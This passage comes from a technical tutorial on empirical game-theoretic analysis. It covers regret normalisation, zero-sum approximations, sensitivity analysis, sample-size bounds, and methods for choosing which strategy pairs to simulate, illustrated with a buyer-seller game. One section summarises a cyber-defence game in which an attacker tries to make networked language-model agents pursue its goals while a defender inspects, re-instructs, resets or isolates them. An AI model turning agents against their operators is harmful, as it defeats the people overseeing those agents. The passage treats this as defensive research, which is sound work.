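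The safest strategy, the one with the best guaranteed average payoff, can change too. In the original game, the seller's safest strategy is to always be honest, which guarantees 2. With the platform's payment, it is to be honest three times in five, which guarantees 3.2. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) shows that for any Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, one can construct another game with the same equilibria in which that equilibrium gives the same payoffs, but both players do at least as well by playing safe. So knowing the equilibria isn't enough to tell whether the players would do better by playing safe.

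Regret also depends on the scale of the payoffs. When the buyer and seller each toss a fair coin, the buyer's regret is 0.75 and the seller's is 0.25. If the analyst records the seller's payoffs in cents and the buyer's in dollars, the seller's regret becomes 25. The profile's regret is the larger of the two, so the profile changes from a 0.75-Nash equilibrium to a 25-Nash equilibrium. Reducing the buyer's regret to zero would not change the profile's regret, and an algorithm that searched for the profile with the lowest regret would mostly improve the seller's play.

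The simplest remedy is to report a regret for each role, with its unit. Another is to divide each role's regret by the range of its payoffs. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) rescales the attacker's and defender's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so a regret of 0.024 means that neither player could gain more than 2.4% of its range. For a game where the attacker tries to subvert a network of language-model agents, the paper instead reports regret in raw payoff units, about 197,000 for one method and about 21,100 for another. The second method is clearly better, but readers can't tell whether its regret is small without knowing the payoff range.

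In the coin-tossing profile, the buyer's payoffs range from −2 to 4 and the seller's from 0 to 5, so their normalised regrets are 12.5% and 5%. These percentages are the same whether the seller's payoffs are in dollars or cents. However, the range can include amounts that a role does not control. If the platform paid the seller 100 for each verification, the seller's range would grow to 100 and its normalised regret would fall to 0.25%, although its incentives would not change.

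A better divisor is the most the role could gain by changing strategy in any profile of the table. This is 4 for the buyer and 3 for the seller, which gives normalised regrets of about 19% and 8%. These percentages stay the same if a role's payoffs are rescaled or if it receives an added payment that depends only on the other role's strategy. They still depend on which strategies are in the table, since adding a disastrous one increases the divisor, so the raw regrets are worth publishing as well.

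### The zero-sum shortcut

An analyst often knows what one role wants but not the other. A bank can estimate its losses from an attack more easily than it can estimate what the attack is worth to the criminal. A common shortcut is to give the second role the negative of the first role's payoff. Here is the result when the seller gets the negative of the buyer's payoff:

| | Seller is honest | Seller overstates |
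|---|---|---|
| **Buyer verifies** | 3, −3 | 2, −2 |
| **Buyer trusts** | 4, −4 | −2, 2 |

Overstating is now *dominant* for the seller, meaning it earns more than honesty whatever the buyer does. The buyer's best response is to verify, so the predicted outcome is that the seller always overstates and the buyer always verifies. In the original game, the seller overstates 1/5 of the time and the buyer verifies 3/5 of the time. The shortcut has changed the seller's aim from making money to making the buyer lose money. By the original payoffs, the seller earns nothing at the predicted outcome and would gain 2 by switching to honesty.

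The zero-sum shortcut needs only one payoff function, and it also makes two-player games easier to solve. Analysts can solve two-player zero-sum games quickly by linear programming, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints. For two-player games in general, Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that no known algorithm is guaranteed to run in polynomial time. A zero-sum game also has a unique *value* by von Neumann's minimax theorem, which *Information Leakage Games* (2017) sets out for attackers and defenders. Each player's expected payoff is therefore the same in every equilibrium, so the analyst does not have to choose between equilibria even if there are several.

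Zero-sum solutions can also be useful for choosing a strategy when they predict behavior badly. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022) proves that a defender who solves the zero-sum game built from its own losses is guaranteed a minimum outcome whatever the attacker wants, provided the attacker uses only actions in the model. In the example, a buyer who always verifies gets at least 2, while one who verifies three times in five, as in the original equilibrium, averages only 0.4 if the seller always overstates. If the seller does have the original payoffs, it will respond to constant verification by being honest, and the buyer will get 3.

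A zero-sum game is a fair approximation for predicting both sides' behaviour when one side's gain closely follows the other's loss, even if the two are not equal. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) uses the fact that the equilibrium stays the same if the attacker's payoff is a negative multiple of the defender's plus a constant. A zero-sum model also wrongly counts the defender's spending on security as a gain to the attacker. By the invariance result, this error does not change the equilibrium, because the amount depends only on the defender's choice.

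The attacker's own costs, however, vary with the attacker's choice. In the model of *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), the defender's payoff can be a fixed negative multiple of the attacker's only if attacks are free. Treating it as one is therefore a poor approximation for an attacker who would give up or switch targets if an attack cost too much.

When the analyst knows both payoff functions, the invariance result sometimes allows an exact conversion. In the original buyer and seller table, honesty adds 3 to the total payoff whatever the buyer does, and trusting adds 1 whatever the seller does. We can therefore subtract 3 from the buyer's payoff whenever the seller is honest. From the seller's payoff we subtract 2 when the buyer verifies and 3 when the buyer trusts. Each amount depends only on the other role's choice, so the equilibrium can't change,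 and the result is zero-sum:

| | Seller is honest | Seller overstates |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer verifies** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |
| **Buyer trusts** | 1, −1 | −2, 2 |

This game has the same equilibrium as the original game, 3/5 and 1/5. The earlier prediction went wrong because it ignored the seller's payoffs. Tewolde notes that researchers have used conversions like this to extend fast zero-sum solvers to other games.

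Scoring each player by its payoff minus the other's also makes any two-player game zero-sum, but it changes what the players want. If the buyer and seller each cared only about this difference, the buyer would verify nine times in ten and the seller would overstate one time in ten.

### Varying the payoff weights

Since many of the numbers are judgements, the analyst should vary them, solve the game again and report which conclusions survive. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. In the original buyer and seller example, verifying costs the buyer 1, and overstating to a trusting buyer earns the seller 5. Changing one of these at a time gives:

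| Cost of verifying | Seller's payoff from fooling a trusting buyer | Buyer verifies | Seller overstates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3/5 | 1/10 |
| 3 | 5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 10 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1 | never | never |

When verification costs less, the seller overstates less often, because the seller's mixture has to keep the buyer indifferent between verifying and trusting. The buyer does not verify more often. An error in one role's payoffs can therefore cause an error in the other role's predicted behaviour. The conclusion that the seller is usually honest holds for every change to the seller's payoff in the table, but fails if verifying costs more than 2.5. The conclusion that the buyer usually verifies holds at all three verification costs, but fails if fooling a trusting buyer earns the seller 4 or less.

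If the payoff is a weighted sum and the analyst has saved the average of each component, such as the price and the time taken, they can change the weights and solve the game again without new simulations. But if they trained the agents to maximise the old payoffs, the payoff table may not contain the strategies that would do best under the new ones.

*Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) varies how heavily the attacker and defender weigh costs against rewards, because no data could determine the weights. The defence it recommends remained the best of those compared in every setting. In all 25 settings tested in *Beyond Best Response* (2026), a defence that allows for mistakes by the attacker beat one that assumes perfect play. Its advantage ranged from 46% to 175%, so it is much more certain that this defence is better than how much better it is. The paper tried five values for each of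 five parameters, changing one parameter at a time rather than testing all 3,125 combinations, so the result might not hold when two parameters change together.

Analysts can also measure how much a player would lose by guessing wrong about the opponent. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) varies the attacker's payoffs and beliefs over a plausible set. For each possibility, it calculates how much the defender loses by following the original recommendation instead of the best decision for that case. If the loss is always small, the defender does not need to know exactly what the attacker wants.

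Prakash and Wellman (2015) applied sensitivity analysis in an EGTA study of computer security, where an attacker and a defender compete for ten servers over 1,000 time steps. The attacker can probe a server to try to take control of it, but each probe has a cost. The defender can reset a server, which takes it offline for seven steps. Prakash and Wellman simulated all 240 combinations of 12 attacker strategies and 20 defender strategies, and solved 43 versions of the game. The versions differed in the cost of a probe, the share of servers a player needed to hold, each side's objective, and how reliably the defender detected probes.

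In one group of versions, the defender wanted to keep the servers running and detected every probe, while the attacker wanted to control them. All nine combinations of probe cost and required share of servers had an equilibrium in which frequent resets deterred the attacker completely. When detection was unreliable and the probe cost was medium, no equilibrium deterred the attacker if the players needed a majority of the servers or more.

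The analysis also showed that one payoff function was badly chosen. When the defender cared only about keeping the attacker out, there was always an equilibrium in which it reset the servers so often that they were essentially never available. Few real defenders would accept that, so Prakash and Wellman focused on defenders who also needed their servers to work.

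## Estimating the payoffs from a limited number of runs

Two runs of the same profile rarely give the same payoffs, because the simulator may draw new private values each time and language models generate text partly at random. Every average in the payoff table therefore contains some sampling error, which can change the solution.

### Spurious equilibria

In the buyer and seller example, suppose a few unlucky runs lower the buyer's average payoff for trusting an honest seller from 4 to 2.9. Verifying now appears to earn the buyer more than trusting, whatever the seller does. In the empirical game, the buyer therefore always verifies, and the seller's best response is honesty. This is an equilibrium that the restricted game lacks, which Wellman and colleagues call a *spurious equilibrium*.

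The same error gives the real equilibrium of 3/5 and 1/5 a regret of 0.35 in the empirical game, so an analyst who accepted only zero regret would reject it.

Wellman and colleagues measured how common spurious equilibria are in 100 randomly generated auctions, each with three bidders, four goods and three bidding strategies. They estimated the payoffs of all 27 pure profiles and accepted a profile as an approximate equilibrium if its estimated regret was within a tolerance based on the number of runs. They accepted many spurious equilibria with 100 runs per profile, and steadily fewer with 200, 500 and 1,000.

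### A guarantee for every equilibrium

If every payoff in the empirical game is within ε of its exact value, two things follow:

- Every equilibrium of the restricted game is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the empirical game.
- Every 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the empirical game is a 4ε-Nash equilibrium of the restricted game.

Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) prove both statements with one argument in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*. The payoff of a mixed profile is a weighted average of the payoffs of pure profiles, so its error is also at most ε. In an equilibrium of the restricted game, no player can gain in exact payoffs by switching strategy. In the empirical game, the estimate for the new strategy can be up to ε too high and the estimate for the old one up to ε too low, so a switch can appear to gain at most 2ε, which proves the first statement. The second statement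 holds because the same errors can make a switch's gain look at most 2ε smaller than it is. If no switch appears to gain more than 2ε, none gains more than 4ε in exact payoffs.

The 2ε-Nash equilibria of the empirical game therefore include every Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, and each has a regret of at most 4ε in the restricted game. An exact equilibrium of the empirical game has a regret of at most 2ε in the restricted game. In the example above, the largest error is 1.1, so the spurious equilibrium's regret of 1 is within the bound of 2.2.

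The guarantee limits regret, but it does not limit how far the probabilities can be from those of a real equilibrium. A player who is almost indifferent between two strategies can move a lot of probability from one to the other and lose little payoff. A study that reports "the seller overstates 20% of the time" therefore needs more evidence for the 20% than for the claim that nobody can gain much by switching.

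### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that works for any distribution of payoffs, provided they stay within a known range. If the range has width c, the average of m independent runs satisfies

P(|average − exact payoff| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/c²).

Suppose the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to be 95% confident that the error is at most 0.05. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 shows that estimating a single payoff requires 738 runs.

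A table has many payoffs, and the guarantee requires all of them to be accurate at the same time. With ten strategies for each of two roles, there are 100 pairs of strategies and 200 payoffs. If each payoff had a 5% chance of a larger error, about ten of them would be expected to have one. The usual correction is the *union bound*: the chance that at least one payoff fails is no more than the sum of the individual chances. The analyst therefore allows each payoff a failure probability of 0.05/200. For K payoffs and a total failure probability of δ, the requirement becomes

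m ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ln(2 × 200/0.05) = ln 8,000 ≈ 8.99. Dividing this by 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 gives 1,798 runs per pair, or 179,800 in all. If each run were a one-minute conversation, running them one at a time would take about 125 days. The analyst could then be 95% confident that any exact equilibrium of the empirical game has a regret of at most 0.1.

Halving the error to 0.025 quadruples the number of runs needed per pair, to 7,190. Adding strategies has little effect on the number of runs per pair, because K appears only inside the logarithm, but it greatly increases the number of pairs. With 100 strategies per role and an error of 0.05, each pair needs 2,719 runs and the whole table needs 27 million.

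The runs must be independent of each other, but the payoffs within a run can be related, as a buyer's and a seller's payoffs from the same deal usually are. An earlier bound by Tuyls and colleagues was slightly tighter but assumed that the agents' payoffs were independent. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues avoid this assumption, and give the example of a game where snow raises everyone's payoffs and rain lowers them. Every run must also come from the same distribution. This condition fails if a provider updates a hosted model halfway through the study.

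### Getting more from each run

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which payoffs jump between the two ends of their range. Bennett's inequality also uses the variance, so it needs fewer runs when payoffs stay close to their average. If v is the largest variance of any payoff in the table, the survey by Wellman and colleagues gives the requirement as

m ≥ 2 ln(2K/δ) × (c/(3ε) + v/ε²).

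In the ten-by-ten table, suppose no payoff has a standard deviation above 0.1, so v = 0.01. The formula then gives 192 runs per pair, compared with 1,798 from Hoeffding's inequality. If the variance were 0.25, the largest possible for payoffs between 0 and 1, the formula would give 1,918, which is slightly more than Hoeffding's. An analyst rarely knows the variance in advance. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) uses a version of the formula that estimates the variance from the same runs and adds an allowance for the error in that estimate.

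The analyst can also save runs by correcting for luck. Suppose the value of the goods to the buyer averages 50 by design, but happened to average 52 in the runs of one pair. If each extra unit of value typically raises the buyer's payoff by 0.4, the analyst can subtract 0.8 from the buyer's average payoff. This method, called *control variates*, needs a quantity that is correlated with the payoff and whose exact average is known. If the correlation is ρ, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of about 0.7 halves the number of runs needed for the same accuracy.

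In the Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game, each run took seven hours of computing time, and customer demand varied greatly between runs and strongly affected the agents' profits. Wellman and colleagues report that correcting for demand reduced the simulation required by up to 50%. Where studies of language-model agents draw private values at random, as in the meeting and fruit-trading games, they could correct for those values in the same way.

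The *bootstrap* gives a more realistic idea of the error in the estimates, though it does not improve the estimates themselves. The survey's example is an auction with two bidders, two goods and two bidding strategies, with only 20 runs per cell of the table. The payoffs have a range of 28, and Bennett's inequality guarantees only that each estimate is within about 5.63 of its exact value. The guaranteed bound on regret is twice that, about 11.3, which is of little use for payoffs of this size.

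To apply the bootstrap, Wellman and colleagues first solved the empirical game. In its symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses the lower bid with probability 0.35. For each cell of the payoff table, they then drew 20 payoffs at random from the 20 they had, allowing repeats, and averaged them. This produced a slightly different table, in which they calculated the regret of the original equilibrium. They did this 50 times. The mean regret was 0.24, the median was 0.16, and 95% of the values were at most 0.72. The game was simple enough to solve exactly, so they could also calculate the actual regret, which was 0.01.

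The survey reports that Wiedenbeck and colleagues, who introduced this use of the bootstrap in 2014, found it well calibrated in many games. But it has no guarantee, and Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be too optimistic when payoffs are skewed or have outliers. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous purchase in one deal out of 100. The chance that 20 runs contain no such purchase is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Resampling runs without a disastrous purchase can never produce one, so the bootstrap would not reflect that risk.

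### Which errors affect regret

The 2ε guarantee depends on the largest error in the table, even if that error is for a pair of strategies that nobody uses. Lanier and colleagues derive a bound that weights each pair's error by the probability that the opponent's equilibrium mixture assigns to the opponent's strategy in that pair.

Take an equilibrium of the empirical game in which the buyer plays strategy i with probability xᵢ and the seller plays strategy j with probability yⱼ. Let Δᵢⱼ be the error in the buyer's payoff for that pair, meaning the estimate minus the exact value. Against the seller's mixture, the estimate for the buyer's strategy i is too high by

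eᵢ = Σⱼ yⱼΔᵢⱼ,

and the estimate for the buyer's whole mixture is too high by ē = Σᵢ xᵢeᵢ. Let V be the buyer's estimated payoff at the equilibrium. No strategy appears to earn more than V, so the exact payoff of strategy i is at most V − eᵢ. The exact payoff of the buyer's mixture is V − ē. Switching to strategy i therefore gains at most ē − eᵢ, which gives

buyer's regret ≤ ē + maxᵢ(−eᵢ).

The same argument gives a bound for the seller, and the profile's regret is at most the larger of the two bounds. If the solver found only an approximate equilibrium of the empirical game, the bound must also include the profile's regret in that game.

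Only overestimating the payoffs of the strategies the buyer uses, or underestimating those of the alternatives, can increase the bound. Overestimation is a particular risk because a strategy with an overestimated payoff is more likely to enter the equilibrium.

Replacing the errors by their absolute values gives simpler but looser bounds. Suppose the buyer's payoff for trusting a seller who overstates is estimated at −1 instead of −2, and every other payoff is exact. The buyer is now indifferent when 3 − q = 4 − 5q, so the seller overstates with probability 1/4 instead of 1/5. The buyer still verifies with probability 3/5. The error against the seller's mixture is 0 for verifying and 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 for trusting. From loosest to tightest, the bounds are:

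| Bound on the buyer's regret | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the largest error in the table | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Twice the largest weighted error of any strategy | 2 × 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The largest weighted error, plus the average over the buyer's mixture | 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25 | 0.35 |
| The same two terms, keeping the signs of the errors | 0 + 0.4 × 0.25 | 0.10 |

With exact payoffs, verifying earns the buyer 2.75 against this seller and trusting earns 2.5. The buyer's mixture earns 0.6 × 2.75 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 2.65, so the actual regret is 0.10. The tightest bound equals this regret because both of the buyer's strategies have the same estimated payoff.

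It follows that an analyst does not need the whole table to check an equilibrium. The buyer's regret depends on how each of the buyer's strategies does against the strategies in the seller's support, and the seller's regret depends on the reverse. If the roles have n₁ and n₂ strategies, and the equilibrium uses s₁ and s₂ of them, the number of pairs to simulate is

n₁s₂ + n₂s₁ − s₁s₂.

With ten strategies per role and two in each support, this is 20 + 20 − 4 = 36 pairs out of 100. At 1,798 runs each, checking the equilibrium takes 64,728 runs instead of 179,800. Errors in the payoffs of the other 64 pairs don't affect the equilibrium's regret, but they may affect which equilibrium the analyst finds, because the solver uses the whole table.

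All four bounds in the example contain the exact errors, so an analyst can calculate them only if the true payoffs are already known. Lanier and colleagues say in their conclusion that the tight bounds need no access to the true payoffs, but in their experiments they calculate these bounds from the true payoffs of test games. In practice, an analyst can calculate a looser *certificate*, which assumes that every untested alternative earns the highest possible payoff.

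For example, suppose the analyst has simulated the warranty from the first section only against honest sellers, where it earns 3.5. The buyer's highest possible payoff is 4, so against a seller who overstates one time in five, the warranty could earn at most 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.6. The buyer's equilibrium payoff is 2.8, so the buyer's regret is at most 0.8. Simulating the warranty against overstating sellers would lower this bound to the actual regret of 0.2. A real certificate also allows for sampling error.

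That allowance can be large. In a test game with 21 strategies per role, Lanier and colleagues simulated the 80 pairs that mattered four times each. The certificate put regret at no more than about 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the actual regret averaged 0.017. They calculate that a certificate of 0.10 would take 101 runs for each of the 80 pairs, or 8,080 runs, and one of 0.05 would take 32,640. Simulating all 441 pairs four times takes only 1,764 runs. It therefore takes far fewer runs to find a good equilibrium than to prove that it is good.

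### Choosing which pairs to simulate

The formula for the number of pairs assumes that the analyst already has an equilibrium to check. Finding one is harder, because the important pairs depend on payoffs that the analyst hasn't estimated yet.

*Minimum-regret-first search*, which Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2008, keeps a provisional regret for every profile simulated so far. This is the largest gain from any deviation tested, so further tests can raise it but not lower it. At each step, the analyst takes the profile with the lowest provisional regret and simulates one of its untested deviations. Once the analyst has tested all of a profile's deviations, its provisional regret equals its actual regret.

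In the buyer and seller game, the search might start with a verifying buyer and an honest seller, a profile with a provisional regret of 0. Simulating a trusting buyer raises that regret to 1. The new profile, where the buyer trusts an honest seller, has a provisional regret of 0, so the search examines it next, and simulating an overstating seller raises its regret to 3. The search continues until it has simulated all four profiles, then returns the first one, with a regret of 1. It can't find the mixed equilibrium because it considers only pure profiles. The search saves no simulations in such a small table, but Wellman and colleagues report that in larger games it typically confirms a low-regret profile after simulating a small fraction of the profiles.

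For two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, Fearnley and colleagues proved that both players' regret can be limited to 0.5 without running every pair of strategies. The procedure starts with any buyer strategy, finds the seller's best response to it, and then finds the buyer's best response to that. With ten strategies per role, this takes 19 of the 100 pairs. The buyer then plays its original strategy and the new one with equal probability, while the seller keeps to its best response. Each player is best-responding to the other with probability one half and loses at most 1 otherwise, so neither has a regret above 0.5. However, a regret of half the payoff range is rarely good enough, and finding an exact equilibrium can require every pair in the worst case.

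To find mixed equilibria, an analyst can search over *complete subgames*, which are smaller games whose pairs have all been simulated. The analyst solves a subgame, treats the solution as a candidate equilibrium of the full table, and then simulates every other strategy against the candidate's support. If one earns more than the candidate by a set tolerance, it *refutes* the candidate. Otherwise, the candidate is *confirmed*.

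In the warranty example, the subgame with verifying, trusting and both seller strategies gives the familiar candidate of 3/5 and 1/5. The buyer gains 0.2 by switching to the warranty, which refutes the candidate if the tolerance is below 0.2. The analyst then adds the warranty to the subgame and solves again. In games with more strategies, the analyst will usually have to simulate some missing pairs in the enlarged subgame before solving it. The search ends when at least one candidate is confirmed and none is left to test. In unfavourable cases, this requires simulating the whole table.

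Both searches treat each average as exact. *Progressive sampling with pruning*, developed by Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, accounts for the noise. The analyst simulates every pair a few times, calculates an error bound for each payoff, and stops sampling a payoff if its estimate is already accurate or if the strategy concerned is clearly too poor a response to be part of an equilibrium. The remaining payoffs get a larger batch of runs, and the process repeats until their estimates are accurate enough.

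Mishra and colleagues found a counterexample to the guarantee claimed for a version of the method published in 2020. In their example, one player has two strategies, worth 2 and 1, the other player has no choice, and the target error ε is 0.2. The method stops sampling the worse strategy early, when its estimate is 1.45. The estimate for the better strategy later settles at 1.8, within the target error. The worse strategy therefore appears to have a regret of 0.35, which is below 2ε (0.4), so it counts as a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the empirical game. Its actual regret is 1, which exceeds the guaranteed maximum of 4ε (0.8).

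The corrected method drops a payoff on these grounds only when even a cautious estimate of its regret exceeds the target error plus the current error in that payoff, so the error in a payoff dropped this way can't exceed half its estimated regret. Mishra and colleagues prove that any exact equilibrium of the resulting table, pure or mixed, then has a regret of at most 2ε in the restricted game. In random zero-sum games with 40 strategies per player, the method used over 40% fewer runs at small target errors than dropping only the payoffs that were already accurate. A variant with guarantees only for pure equilibria used over 50% fewer.

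### Predicting the payoffs that are not simulated

Progressive sampling must still run every pair several times before it can drop any. With slow simulators, the budget may not cover even one run of each. Lanier and colleagues propose *regret-weighted payoff sampling*, which simulates a few pairs and predicts the rest. It was designed for payoff tables that grow as new strategies are added, and it uses runs from earlier rounds to help predict the new payoffs.

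The method describes each strategy by a list of numbers, such as its average actions in a fixed set of test situations. Three small neural networks then learn to predict the payoffs for a pair of strategies from these lists. Each network trains on a different random resample of the pairs simulated so far, so the spread of their predictions shows how uncertain the estimate is.

The method next estimates how much each pair matters. It fills in the table with payoffs drawn from the predictions, solves it, and repeats this 32 times, leaving out some strategies each time. Solving takes almost no time compared with simulating. It averages the resulting probabilities for each strategy and mixes in a small uniform probability, in case all the solutions have missed an important strategy. The score of a pair is

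probability of the first strategy × probability of the second × uncertainty of the prediction.

A pair whose strategies have probabilities 0.4 and 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 0.02. A much less certain pair, with an uncertainty of 0.5 but probabilities of 0.05 each, scores 0.00125. The method simulates the highest-scoring pair 85% of the time and a random pair the other 15%. Lanier and colleagues prove that a long-run guarantee requires some randomness. Two strategies can behave identically in every test situation and very differently elsewhere, so a fixed rule based on the descriptions and past payoffs could miss a decisive strategy forever.

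The score favours pairs in which both strategies are likely to be used, but regret also depends on what a player could gain by switching to an unused strategy. The uniform probability and the random picks only partly correct for this, and Lanier and colleagues leave a better-targeted score to future work.

### Experiments on synthetic games

Lanier and colleagues first tested the method on two games whose exact payoffs they knew. In one, each strategy has a hidden quality, and the payoffs depend on the product of the qualities of the two chosen strategies. The other is Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders divide five soldiers among three fields that they value differently. Both games have 21 strategies per role and payoffs between 0 and 1. Each experiment began with three strategies per role and grew to fourteen over twelve rounds. In each round, the method could simulate 5% of the pairs,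 with four runs each. Each experiment used 256 runs in total, while simulating every pair would have taken 784.

The alternatives included minimum-regret-first search, random selection, and *information-gain search*, which picks the profile expected to reveal the most about where the equilibrium is. The table gives the average regret over sixteen repetitions, measured against all 21 strategies per role:

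| Method | Runs | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-weighted sampling | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Information-gain search | 256 | 0.113 | 0.276 |
| Random selection | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Progressive sampling | 256 | 0.223 | 0.627 |
| Every pair simulated | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Regret-weighted sampling had the lowest regret of the methods limited to 256 runs. In the hidden-quality game, it did slightly better than simulating every pair, but the difference could be due to chance. In Colonel Blotto, simulating every pair was clearly better.

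The difference between the games fits the formula for the number of pairs that affect regret. The equilibria of the hidden-quality game use two strategies per role, so 80 of the 441 pairs (18%) affect regret. Those of Colonel Blotto use twelve per role, which raises the number to 360 (82%). An analyst can estimate the supports before simulating many pairs, and if most pairs turn out to affect regret, it makes sense to simulate all of them.

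In both games, the predictions accounted for 62% of the total improvement and the score for 38%. In the hidden-quality game, random selection with a flat average for the missing payoffs had a regret of 0.113. Replacing the flat average with predictions reduced this to 0.058, and adding the score reduced it further to 0.024.

The hidden-quality game is a favourable test for the method because the game's payoffs follow a pattern that is easy to predict from the descriptions. When Lanier and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random numbers, the method's regret over five repetitions was 0.060, about the same as the 0.053 of minimum-regret-first search. The test was unfavourable for progressive sampling, because its published schedule starts with 294 runs per pair and the budget in the last round allowed it to simulate only ten pairs. With a budget of 100 times the whole table, two versions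 of progressive sampling did about as well as regret-weighted sampling.

### Experiments on cyber-defence simulators

The next tests used CyGym, a simulator in which an attacker tries to take over machines on a network and a defender responds without seeing everything that happens. Lanier and colleagues gave every method the payoffs for five strategies per role, then added one strategy to each role, which left 11 strategy pairs to simulate. Regret-weighted sampling reached its lowest regret after simulating one pair, whereas random selection and minimum-regret-first search needed most of the 11. Predicting the payoffs but choosing the pairs at random worked almost as well, so choosing pairs by score contributed little.

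They also built the Agentic Network Security Game, which replaces the machines with language-model agents that pass work to each other. The attacker tries to make agents pursue the attacker's goals, and the effect can spread from one agent to the next. The defender can inspect an agent, give it new instructions, reset it or cut it off from the others. Neither side can be certain which agents are affected. The two sides value the outcomes independently, so the game is general-sum.

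Here every method started with the payoffs for six strategies per role, and adding a seventh to each role created 13 new pairs. Choosing pairs by score again reached the lowest regret after one pair. Choosing them at random, with the same predictions, left a regret of about 21,100 payoff units after one pair, 18,800 after two and 15,700 after three. It reached the lowest level after the fourth. Using the score therefore helped in this game, but it saved only three pairs. Progressive sampling did not have enough runs to simulate any pair, so its regret stayed at about 197,000.

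These tables are small, and the regrets cover only the six or seven strategies per role in them. The strategies were also described in much less detail than in the synthetic games. Each description was just a label, from which the method could learn only that a strategy tends to do well or badly. In the game with language-model agents, the neural networks predicted the missing payoffs worse than a flat average did. Lanier and colleagues replaced the networks with a simpler model that combines one number for each attacker strategy with one for each defender strategy.

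On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, the method had no advantage. Every method that simulated any pairs had a regret within about 0.015 of zero. The differences between the strategies' payoffs were smaller than the noise in the simulations, so simulating different pairs could not have shown much about which strategies were better.

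## Solving a game whose roles differ

Once the payoff table is ready, the analyst has to find its equilibria. This took two short equations in the buyer and seller example. Tables with more strategies or more roles need an algorithm, and they may have several equilibria that favour different roles.

### A penalty for the seller

Each role's equilibrium mixture keeps the other role indifferent among the strategies it mixes over, so the mixture depends on the other role's payoffs. A policy that changes one role's payoffs can therefore have the surprising effect of changing the other role's behavior.

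Suppose a platform fines sellers caught overstating, cutting their payoff when caught from 0 to −5. If the buyer verifies with probability p, overstating now earns −5p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 10p, while honesty still earns 2. The seller is indifferent when p = 3/10, so the fine halves how often the buyer verifies. The buyer's payoffs have not changed, so the seller still overstates 1/5 of the time.

The fine does not make sellers more honest, and it leads buyers to check less. The share of deals in which a trusting buyer receives overstated goods rises from 2/5 × 1/5 = 8% to 7/10 × 1/5 = 14%. Average payoffs stay at 2.8 for the buyer and 2 for the seller. The sensitivity analysis showed that cheaper verification, unlike the fine, would reduce overstating.

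This result assumes that buyers adjust how often they verify. If they verified half the time regardless of the fine, overstating would earn the seller 2.5 without the fine and 0 with it, so the fine would eliminate overstating.

### Testing every support

*Support enumeration* tries every combination of strategies that the roles might use. For each combination, the analyst solves for the mixtures that make each role indifferent between its strategies in that combination. The result is an equilibrium if all the probabilities are valid and no strategy outside the combination earns more. A two-player game is *nondegenerate* if no mixture has more pure best responses than strategies played with positive probability. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) shows that both players use the same number of strategies in every equilibrium of such a game, so the analyst can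 skip combinations where the numbers differ.

Take the example with a warranty, and suppose that a seller who overstates under warranty earns 1 after paying for repairs. None of the six pure profiles is an equilibrium. That leaves three combinations, in which the buyer uses two strategies and the seller uses both:

| Buyer's two strategies | Seller overstates | Buyer's probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
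| Verify, trust | 1/5 | 3/5, 2/5 | Fails: the warranty earns 3, not 2.8 |
| Verify, warranty | 1/3 | −1, 2 | Fails: not valid probabilities |
| Trust, warranty | 1/7 | 1/4, 3/4 | Equilibrium |

The number of combinations grows quickly. With ten strategies per role there are 184,755, and with twenty there are about 138 billion.

A faster method looks only at mixtures where the other role's best response changes. As the seller's rate of overstating rises from 0 to 1, the buyer's best response changes from trusting to the warranty at 1/7, and from the warranty to verifying at 1/3. This method skips the first row of the table, because at 1/5 the warranty is strictly better than both alternatives. For two roles with n strategies each, von Stengel gives the maximum number of candidates as about 2.6ⁿ, compared with 4ⁿ for support enumeration. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt,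 Theobald and von Stengel, 2026) calls lrsNash, a program of this kind, the best method for finding all the equilibria of a two-player game.

A game can have many equilibria. Suppose a buyer and a seller each choose one of ten platforms, and both earn 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. For every non-empty set of platforms, there is an equilibrium in which both choose uniformly at random from that set, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 equilibria. The number is much smaller if one role has only a few strategies. Ickstadt and colleagues prove that a nondegenerate game with three strategies for one role and ten for the other has at most 21 equilibria.

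### Following a path to one equilibrium

The *Lemke-Howson algorithm*, published in 1964, finds a single equilibrium without listing the candidates. It temporarily lets one strategy break the rule that every strategy in use must be a best response. In the original buyer and seller game, let that strategy be verifying:

1. The buyer always verifies, and the seller's best response is honesty.
2. The buyer's best response to honesty is to trust, so the buyer moves probability from verifying to trusting. When the probability of trusting reaches 2/5, overstating becomes as good as honesty for the seller.
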